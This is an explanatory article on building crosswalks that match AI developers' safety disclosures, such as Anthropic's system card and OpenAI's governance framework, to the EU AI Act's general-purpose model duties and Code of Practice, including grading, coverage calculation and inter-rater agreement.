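# Crosswalks between voluntary AI safety disclosures and the EU AI Act

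## The disclosures, the law and the purpose of a crosswalk

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish company-wide safety policies, safety reports on individual models and, more recently, safety documents written with regulators in mind. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places duties on many of these companies, and several of those duties concern the same subjects as the documents, such as testing, security and training data. A crosswalk is a table that matches passages of one document to the requirements of another and shows how well they match. A crosswalk between a developer's safety disclosures and the AI Act shows which legal duties the disclosures relate to and which they do not.

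Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model. Its short passage on gathering training data states that the company's web crawler, ClaudeBot, follows industry-standard practice on robots.txt, the file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages they may visit. A crosswalk would identify which legal duty, if any, this statement helps to meet.

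The closest provision is Article 53(1)(c) of the Act, which requires the company behind a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting the objections of rights holders who do not want their works mined for data. The statement is relevant because a robots.txt file is one way to express such an objection. But the statement concerns only one crawler, while Anthropic also trained the model on public and private datasets, about which it says only that it conducts due diligence. The statement also describes a practice rather than the policy the Act requires. A careful crosswalk would record the passage as a partial match and note both gaps.

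Other passages in the same document are harder to match to a legal duty. Anthropic tested whether a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated (so easy that strong models score about the same). Article 55(1)(a) requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The passage is good evidence that an evaluation took place, but matching the text of the disclosure to the text of the Act cannot show whether a saturated test meets that standard. Some passages match no duty in Articles 53 and 55, such as the system card's long chapter on the model's own welfare.

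### Who uses a crosswalk

A developer can use a crosswalk to find gaps before a regulator does and to avoid rewriting the same explanation for each jurisdiction. A customer that builds a product on the developer's model can use one to find the information it needs for its own legal duties. Regulators can use one to decide what to request, and researchers can use one to compare companies and measure coverage, the share of duties that a disclosure addresses.

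A developer's own staff can use internal records, which outsiders cannot see, to fill blank rows in a crosswalk. When an outside researcher leaves a row blank, the company has published nothing on that point but may still have done the work.

### The documents developers publish

A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It typically sets thresholds of dangerous capability and ties safeguards to them. Such policies spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. It also notes that most risk management initiatives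 remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, test results and safeguards. It also reports whether the model has reached the thresholds set in the developer's framework. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that its new model had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. The card runs to more than 200 pages and also covers cyber capabilities, resistance to misuse, alignment and ordinary performance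 benchmarks.

The newest type of document is the compliance framework. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, for example, sets out how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk under both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice. These documents are becoming less voluntary. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, notes in its guide to the new laws that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and exposes them to fines of up to $1 million per violation if they break it. It is therefore safer to say "safety disclosure", meaning any document in which a developer describes its safety practices or a model's risks, whether or not a law requires it.

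The system card names an Irish subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland, Limited, as the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. The AI Act defines a provider as the company or person that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This matters for a crosswalk because most of the Act's duties for models fall on the provider, which may not be the company that published the report.

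### The two tracks of the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from practices that the law bans to systems that it barely regulates. For a crosswalk, the important division is between the rules for high-risk AI systems and the rules for general-purpose AI models.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for. The European Commission's examples include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or education, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and run a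 quality management system. It must also complete a conformity assessment to show, before sale, that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The second track covers general-purpose AI models, regardless of how they are used. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many systems. Every provider of such a model has the duties in Article 53. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes this risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model. As METR explains, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it.

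The table summarizes the duties set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, and on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page.

| Provision | What the provider must do | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
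| Article 53(1)(b) | Supply information on the model's capabilities and limits | Companies that intend to build the model into their own systems |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No set recipient |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template | The public |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | No set recipient |
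| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | No set recipient |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No set recipient |

Only one of the eight duties, the summary of training content, requires publication. A provider could in principle meet the other seven without publishing anything. A provider that publishes an excellent system card could still have to give the AI Office a document in another form. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in the table, unless their model carries systemic risk.

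Safety frameworks and system cards describe models, so they belong mainly with the second track. The two tracks overlap when a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. For example, a recruitment company that builds a CV-sorting tool on such a model is the provider of a high-risk system, and it needs information about the model to document that system properly. Article 53(1)(b) is partly meant to provide that information. Article 25(4), in the amended wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, will also require the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the model's supplier must give. A crosswalk for the recruitment company therefore needs rows from both tracks, while one for the model's developer may need only the second track's rows unless the developer also sells high-risk systems.

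### The Code of Practice

The Act's wording is brief, and terms such as "state of the art" and "adequate level" leave a great deal open, so a crosswalk built on the statute alone would have few rows and much of it would be disputed. Most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, and both the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

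The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters address the obligations in Article 53 and concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter addresses the obligations in Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

The first two chapters contain one commitment each. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Transparency chapter commits a signatory to complete a standard Model Documentation Form before release, keep it for at least ten years, and give companies that build on the model the information they need, normally within 14 days. The Copyright chapter commits a signatory to adopt a copyright policy and follow five measures. One requires its crawlers to obey robots.txt in line with RFC 9309, the technical standard for such files, and another forbids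 it to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers. Anthropic's passage on ClaudeBot fits this chapter far better than it fits the statute, because the company also states there that it does not access pages behind a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. But the passage does not address two other measures, on infringing outputs and complaints from rights holders. Artificialintelligenceact.eu also cautions that even full adherence to the chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which the courts interpret.

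The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments:

1. Write, apply and update a Safety and Security Framework.
2. Identify the systemic risks of the model.
3. Analyse each of them, through model evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring after release.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead.
5. Put safety mitigations in place.
6. Secure the model against theft and unauthorised access.
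7. Submit a Model Report.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, and give those responsible adequate resources.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep records, and publish summaries where necessary.

All signatories to this chapter must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

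The documents under the first and seventh commitments can be mistaken for the ones that developers already publish. The Safety and Security Framework is a safety framework, but the signatory writes it for the AI Office and must send the office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it. The Model Report covers much of the same ground as a system card, but it goes to the AI Office before the model reaches the EU market. It must also justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable, which a system card need not do. METR points out that a signatory must publish summaries of the two documents only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. An outsider who builds a crosswalk from public material is therefore often working from a similar document rather than the one the AI Office receives.

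The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. The developer xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, will provide a third way to show compliance. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers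 unless someone shows otherwise. Following the Code gives no such presumption. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the Union. The July 2026 amendments removed that power. Under the text now on EUR-Lex, the Commission assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the code's adequacy.

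A second code, with a confusingly similar name, covers the transparency of AI-generated content, including the marking and labelling of synthetic text, images, audio and video. More than 180 organisations have signed it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A signature on this code is not evidence of whether the signatory complies with Articles 53 or 55.

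### Two frameworks from outside EU law

Many companies organised their risk work around other documents before the AI Act applied to them, and crosswalks often include these documents as extra columns. One of these is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 for organisations of any size that design, develop or use AI.

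ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation follows the standard, but the certificate covers the organisation's management and not the safety of any one model.

### What applies, and when

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, some of which the EU changed in July 2026. The dates below follow the amended text on EUR-Lex and the consolidated Articles 111 and 113 in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

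| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, including Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III (sensitive uses) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I (regulated products) |

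As of December 2026, the duties for general-purpose models are therefore binding and enforceable. The European Commission announced the start of enforcement in August and opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on these models to report suspected violations. Older models still have some months to comply, but Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has no grace period.

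The rules for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, and the amendments postponed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, attributes the delay in its recitals to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally come under them only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Any crosswalk drawn up before July 2026 probably still has the old dates in its high-risk rows, and these are worth checking first.

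## Building the table: splitting the duties and grading each match

Before comparing any texts, the maker of a crosswalk has to decide who will use it and for what. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out the method NIST uses to connect its cybersecurity and privacy publications to other documents in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477). They point out that many existing mappings show only that two items are related, so users still have to read both documents to learn how. They recommend first writing down five things: the intended users, why they need the mapping, the kinds of items it compares, its direction, and how exhaustive it will be. One sentence can cover all five, for example: "A compliance officer needs to know which duties in Article 55(1) the company's public documents do not address."

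### Direction and version

A crosswalk that runs from the law to the document has one row for each duty, and the mapper searches the disclosure for passages that match it. Duties without a matching passage leave blank rows, so this direction is useful for finding gaps. A crosswalk that runs from the document to the law has one row for each passage and shows what the company could use that passage for. A system card's chapter on model welfare would get a row even though it matches no duty, but a duty the document never addresses would not appear. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers who need only one direction to also look at the pairs from the other direction, because this sometimes reveals relationships they had missed.

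The table also needs a version and date for each text. For the Act, a sensible choice is the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments and appears on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

A mapper should save a copy of each company document and record its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A version number is not enough, because a company may change the text without changing the number. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found nine files that a company had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, with changed text and no new identifier. Two of the nine replacements materially changed a commitment. Whoever updates the table when a company publishes a new version will also need the saved copy.

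### Splitting Article 55 into single duties

A single duty is the smallest part of a legal requirement that a provider can meet or miss separately from the rest. If a provider could do one part of what a sentence requires and neglect another, the sentence contains at least two duties. Article 55(1)(a), for example, requires providers to conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave badly. A provider can run such tests without documenting them, so testing and documenting need separate rows.

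Each row should record who must do what, for which model, by when, and who receives the result. The table below splits the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu into twelve rows, all of which apply to the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act's general start dates are the same for every row, so the timing column gives only the deadlines in the paragraph itself.

| Row | What the provider must do | Timing | Recipient |
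|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Evaluate the model | None stated | None named |
| a2 | Use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art | None stated | None named |
| a3 | Conduct adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks | None stated | None named |
| a4 | Document the adversarial testing | None stated | None named |
| b1 | Assess possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources | None stated | None named |
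| b2 | Mitigate those risks | None stated | None named |
| c1 | Keep track of relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures | None stated | None named |
| c2 | Document that information | None stated | None named |
| c3 | Report it to the AI Office | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| c4 | Report it to national authorities, as appropriate | Without undue delay | National competent authorities |
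| d1 | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model | None stated | None named |
| d2 | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model's physical infrastructure | None stated | None named |

Some of these divisions are judgement calls. Rows a1 and a2 are separate because a disclosure can support one and not the other, as with Anthropic's inconclusive test of an online influence campaign. Adversarial testing has its own rows because the Act introduces it with "including". When coding safety frameworks, Zhu counts a list after "including" as part of the commitment and a list after "for example" as illustration only. Read the same way, the Act makes adversarial testing a requirement.

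Row b1, by contrast, combines risks from the model's development, its placing on the market and its use, all of which the Act names. A stricter mapper could give each of these a row, but one row is defensible because an assessment that ignores one of them is incomplete, and a partial grade can record that. Row c4 applies only if a national authority needs the information. Otherwise, it should be marked "not applicable" and left out of any count.

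The columns for the responsible party and the model become more useful once the table includes Article 53, whose duties do not all apply to the same providers. Article 55(3) requires the people who receive information from providers to treat it as confidential, so it needs no row in a provider's table. The twelve rows also omit a duty outside Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

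Where the statute is too brief to grade against, finer rows can go underneath, most of them from the Code of Practice. For row c3, the Commission has also published a template for reporting serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes the template as giving providers a concrete view of what accountability involves.

### Comparing the scope of a passage and a duty

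The simplest crosswalk only records that a passage and a duty are related. Scarfone and colleagues also describe a more informative style that uses five relations from set theory. The examples below compare invented company statements with row c3, the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

| Relation of passage to duty | Meaning | Invented statement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both cover the same things | "We report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay." |
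| Subset | The duty covers everything in the passage and more | "We report serious cyber incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay." |
| Superset | The passage covers everything in the duty and more | "We report all incidents, serious or minor, and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay." |
| Intersects | They overlap, but each covers something the other does not | "We report all cyber incidents, serious or minor, and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay." |
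| No relationship | They do not overlap | "We interview each model about its preferences before release." |

The mapper must also record whether the comparison is based on wording, meaning or effect. Scarfone and colleagues call these syntactic, semantic and functional rationales, and the choice can change the result. In their example, two NIST frameworks contain nearly identical items, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The items only intersect when judged by wording, but they are equal when judged by meaning, provided that the two words mean the same thing in both documents. Meaning is usually the right basis for a crosswalk to the AI Act, because companies rarely copy the Act's wording.

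"Intersects" is the least informative of the four positive relations because it shows that an overlap exists but not how large or important it is. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style mainly for documents that produce few such pairs. Safety disclosures produce many, since developers wrote most of them for other purposes. Each intersecting row therefore needs a note of what the passage leaves out. In the example above, the note would be "does not cover serious incidents other than cyber incidents".

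The five relations also cannot record a contradiction. A promise to report serious incidents once a year would address the duty in row c3 while committing the company to breach it. Another style in the same NIST report, which records how one item supports another, includes the relation "contrary", and a crosswalk to the Act should borrow it. The relation "equal" also does not mean that two texts have the same legal force. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that crosswalks between the AI Act and voluntary frameworks can mislead because they obscure differences in legal status, in what each text governs and in how it understands risk.

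### Grading the evidence

The relations compare what two texts cover. They do not separate a company that promises to do something from one that has done it, so each match needs a second grade:

- **Mentions:** the document discusses the matter without promising anything, as in "incident reporting is an important part of AI safety".
- **Commits:** the document states that the company will act or always acts in a certain way, as in "we report serious incidents to the AI Office".
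- **Shows:** the document gives details of a completed action, such as the date of a report, what it concerned and what the company changed afterwards.

Statements in the present tense are hard to classify because they could be promises or reports of fact. Anthropic's statement that its crawler follows industry practice on robots.txt is an example. Zhu counts present-tense descriptions in safety frameworks as commitments of the strongest kind, because policy documents normally state standing rules that way. The robots.txt statement is best treated the same way, since Anthropic gives no crawl records or test results with it. A table of results from a named evaluation belongs in the highest grade, although the company is still reporting on its own work.

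Some duties require the company to act and others require it to keep an arrangement in place, so the grade that counts as sufficient varies by row. Row a3 requires adversarial testing, and a promise to test does not show that the company has done it. For row c3, a commitment may be the most a public document can contain if the company has had no serious incident to report. The mapper should set the required grade for each row before reading the disclosure.

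The two grades can then be combined into one result. A row is fully matched if the passages together cover the whole duty (equal or superset) and reach the required grade of evidence. It is partly matched if they cover only part of the duty or fall short of that grade, and unmatched if nothing relevant appears. Each result should come with the quoted passages, their page numbers and a one-line reason, so another reader can check it.

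### Calculating coverage

The usual formula for coverage counts a partial match as half:

coverage = (full matches + 0.5 × partial matches) ÷ number of single duties

Take an invented company whose disclosures receive the following grades against the twelve rows of Article 55(1).

| Part of Article 55(1) | Full | Partial | Unmatched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 88% |
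| (b) Risk assessment and mitigation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| (c) Serious incidents | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13% |
| (d) Cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| All twelve duties | 5 | 4 | 3 | 58% |

The total is (5 + 2) ÷ 12, or 7/12. Giving partial matches half a point is only a convention. Coverage would be 5/12 (42%) if they counted for nothing and 9/12 (75%) if they counted in full.

Weighting the rows can change the figure just as much. The mapper multiplies each row's score by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. If the four evaluation rows count three times as much as the others, the invented company scores 14/20, or 70%. If the four incident rows get the triple weight instead, it scores 8/20, or 40%. The Act does not rank these duties, so the mapper has to choose any weights and should publish the unweighted figure as well.

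The way duties are divided into rows also affects the coverage figure. Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their safety framework revisions left 64% of the material changes unidentified, on a strict reading, when changes were counted by commitment. The share was 49% when the same changes were grouped by section of the document. Similarly, a mapper who uses many rows for each duty a company addresses well, and one row for each of the others, will raise the company's coverage without any change in the disclosure. Coverage figures from two crosswalks are therefore comparable only if both use the same rows.

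The most serious problem is that an average lets strength in one area make up for missing disclosures in another. The invented company has 58% coverage but has published nothing about reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. It may be sending reports privately, but a reader who saw only the percentage would not know to check. Under the law, thorough evaluation does not make up for a missing incident report.

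A geometric mean, which multiplies scores together instead of adding them, partly solves this. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) uses one to rank AI assistants that answer questions about the AI Act, because a single point of failure can make an assistant unusable. An assistant that was always right but took more than 100 seconds to reply would score zero overall. For the invented company, the ordinary average of the four parts is about 63% and the geometric mean is about 50%. The geometric mean penalises the weak part more, but it still does not identify what is missing. It is better to print the unmatched mandatory duties (here c2 and c3, and c4 where it applies) next to the percentage.

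### Grading with two readers

A second person may well grade the same documents differently, so two people should grade every row independently. They should first practise on a document outside the sample, then settle the written rules and keep them unchanged. As a related step, Scarfone and colleagues recommend mapping a representative sample and having other experts review it before the rest of the work begins.

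The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of rows that both readers graded the same. But two readers who graded almost everything "partial" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two coders scored 11 AI benchmarks on eight dimensions and agreed on 81 of the 88 cells, or 92%. The kappa was about 0.85, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly half the cells. On the most contested dimension, kappa was only 0.58. A crosswalk should also report agreement for each article or paragraph if there are enough rows, because low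 agreement on one part may not show in the overall figure.

The grades full, partial and unmatched form an ordered scale, so a disagreement between full and unmatched is worse than one between neighbouring grades. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses a similar scale of 0, 1 and 2. It reports percentage agreement and a quadratically weighted kappa, which counts a two-step disagreement four times as heavily as a one-step one.

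Percentage agreement can be high even when a chance-corrected measure is low. In one of Zhu's checks, new coders agreed with the existing grades on whether a change was material in 93% of cases, yet Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.43. Nearly all of the rows in that check were material, so the coders would have agreed on most of them by chance. Reporting both figures and the number of rows in each grade lets readers see when this has happened. With only twelve rows, a single disagreement changes the percentage by about eight points, so it makes sense to grade several companies' documents before calculating agreement.

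The partial grade is likely to cause the most trouble. Zhu had two AI models classify whether a company had announced a change, partly announced it or not announced it at all. Their alphas against the existing grades were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions, and almost all the disagreements were over the line between "announced" and "partly announced". The coders in these checks were all AI models, so the result may not carry over to human readers. But people with legal training also disagree. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had them rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that fictional AI systems complied with the Act, and obtained an alpha of 0.651. Two raters, one strict and one lenient, caused much of the disagreement, and without them the alpha was 0.786.

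Readers should discuss their disagreements and keep a record of the original grades. If they still disagree, the rule in *Epistemic Norms* is to choose the lower score unless the document explicitly supports the higher one. This suits a crosswalk that looks for gaps, because a false match can leave a missing duty unnoticed, which is worse than having someone recheck a false gap.

### Machine-readable tables and compliance cards

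A crosswalk in a spreadsheet is easy to read but hard to update or combine with others. A machine-readable version stores each row in a fixed format, with an identifier for the duty, the version of each text, the relation and the evidence. NIST's public Online Informative References programme collects mappings in a standard form that both people and software can read.

Several researchers have proposed similar formats for AI documentation. *AI Cards* (2024) describes the intended use and risk management of a high-risk system in one version for people and another for computers. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses separate cards for an AI project, its datasets and its models, so that each supplier can fill in the part it knows best. Every card is a list of attributes with values such as yes, no or a number, and a program applies if-then rules to all the cards to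 predict whether the project complies with the Act. The prediction depends on those values, and someone has to judge whether, for example, cybersecurity is legally "adequate" before entering a yes.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format for the rules that a deployed AI agent must follow, with a section that links them to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. A validator checks that required fields are present, that version numbers and dates have the right form, and that the card contains at least one link to each of the three. These checks catch careless errors and make changes between versions easy to trace. They do not test whether the linked clause is relevant to the rule, so a correctly formatted card that cites the wrong article would pass.

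### What automation can grade

Language models can read the documents, and researchers have tested them on several parts of the task. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, is the closest test to a full crosswalk. Five models compared a British research agenda with nine other policy documents under 15 headings, scoring the similarity under each heading from 0 to 5. The scores varied substantially between models. Three human experts also scored two of the pairs. The experts' scores were mostly close to one another, while the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average, a large error on a six-level scale.

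The score is also poorly suited to legal work. A similarity score has no direction, so a passage that covers half a duty can receive the same score as one that covers twice as much as the duty requires. A zero can mean that the two documents differ or that one of them does not address the subject. Semitsu and colleagues suggest combining several models, for example by majority vote. This would reduce the influence of any one model, but it would not correct an error that most of them share.

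Models did better in *AIReg-Bench*, where they read 120 fictional documentation excerpts and judged compliance with five of the Act's articles on high-risk systems. Their agreement with the median expert ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.624 to 0.863, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts on all but seven excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and stricter on 2%. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The excerpts were also easier to judge than a real system card, because another model had written each one to address a single article, often with a deliberate violation.

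Finding the right provision is a separate skill. Virgolin and colleagues tested eight assistants on 110 questions about the Act, and all eight identified the correct article more often than the correct paragraph. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search, for instance, found 99% of the expected articles and annexes but 90% of the references when the paragraph also had to be correct. A crosswalk needs even more precision because all twelve rows above come from Article 55(1), so an assistant could cite the correct paragraph every time and still confuse cybersecurity with incident reporting.

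Consistent results from an automated grader do not show that its grades are correct. Zhu ran the same model three times over 710 commitments, and the runs agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.86 on whether the company had announced a change. Their agreement with the grades Zhu had settled by reading the texts was only about 0.7, because the model gave the partial grade much more often than Zhu did.

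These results support using a model to search long documents, propose matches and draft reasons, with people making the final decision on each row. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) took this approach when it mapped AI risks to insurance cover. Models helped three human coders find sources and check consistency, but the models' suggestions never counted as votes. Ordinary software can do the mechanical checks, such as whether every quotation appears word for word in the saved file. Rows a2, d1 and d2 will remain difficult for both people and models, because "state of the art" and "adequate" depend on facts about the company's methods and security that a public document may not contain. An accurate entry for those rows is often a quotation, a partial grade and a note of what evidence to request.

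## Mapping a company's safety framework to the systemic-risk duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is a good subject for a first full crosswalk because the company wrote it with the Code of Practice in mind. It is the framework that SB 53 requires in California, and it also serves in the EU as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI, as a signatory of the Code, must give to the AI Office.

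The Code lets a company remove material from the public summary to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The mapper should therefore label a blank row "not in the public summary" rather than "missing".

### What a safety framework has to contain

Most of the requirements for a framework's content are in Measure 1.1 of the Code, whose full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A framework must describe, at a high level, how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, and must include several specific items, such as its criteria for acceptable risk.

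METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document could look like. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain. A key marks each passage by its source:

- one of the specific items in Measure 1.1, or the Act itself
- the general duty in Measure 1.1 to describe processes
- SB 53
- none of these, which covers example methods, processes relevant to Commitments 7 to 10, and best practices

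The marks serve as a built-in crosswalk, so an editor who wants to cut a passage can see which law it came from. But a mark does not mean that the passage meets the requirement, and METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either the Code or SB 53. The last group is not simply optional either, because Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as one that goes beyond best practice.

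METR reads the general duty as covering Commitments 2 to 6, which deal with assessing risks and with safety and security mitigations. The Code's glossary also defines governance measures under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10 as mitigations, so a stricter reader could expect the framework to describe those too. The crosswalk needs rows for Commitment 8 on either reading, because Measure 1.1 separately requires the framework to describe who is responsible for systemic risk.

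A framework is a statement of policy, so a commitment is enough evidence for most of the crosswalk rows based on the Code. But where the Code requires the framework to describe or justify something, the text itself has to do so. Article 55's duties to evaluate models and mitigate risks require evidence of completed work, which a policy can rarely provide.

### The twelve rows of Article 55

| Rows | What OpenAI states | Grade |
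|---|---|---|
| a1–a4: evaluate the model, test it adversarially and document the tests | It runs state-of-the-art evaluations before deployment, uses expert red-teaming and documents the results | Partial (4 rows): no completed tests |
| b1–b2: assess and mitigate systemic risks | It has a process for both and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high | Partial (2 rows): no completed assessment |
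| c1: track serious incidents | It monitors for incidents, sorts them by severity and investigates them | Full |
| c2: document them | It may hold a retrospective to document lessons | Partial |
| c3–c4: report to the AI Office and national authorities | It reports to "appropriate authorities" within the required deadlines | Full (2 rows) |
| d1–d2: ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | It encrypts model weights, controls access and inspects physical sites | Partial (2 rows): adequacy unclear |

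The result is three full matches, nine partial matches and no blanks, or 63% coverage. The lack of blanks is not very informative, because the statute's rows are so broad that almost any serious safety framework will touch on each of them. The Code splits the same duties into much narrower requirements. The tables below cover 35 of these, and OpenAI's document has no match for eight of them.

A perfect score against the Code would not prove that a company meets the statutory duties in the crosswalk. According to the Code's statement of objectives, on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

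### Commitment 1: the framework itself

The rows on acceptable risk appear under Commitment 4 and those on responsibility under Commitment 8, to avoid double counting. Measure 1.2, on carrying out the framework, has no row because a policy is not evidence that the company follows it.

| Measure | What the Code requires | What OpenAI states | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | A high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A section on each step, from identifying risks to security | Full |
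| 1.1(1) | Trigger points for lighter evaluations, with reasons | Lighter evaluations "from time to time", with two possible triggers and no reasons | Partial |
| 1.1(2)(b) | The mitigations needed at each risk tier | It tailors mitigations to a model's capability | Unmatched |
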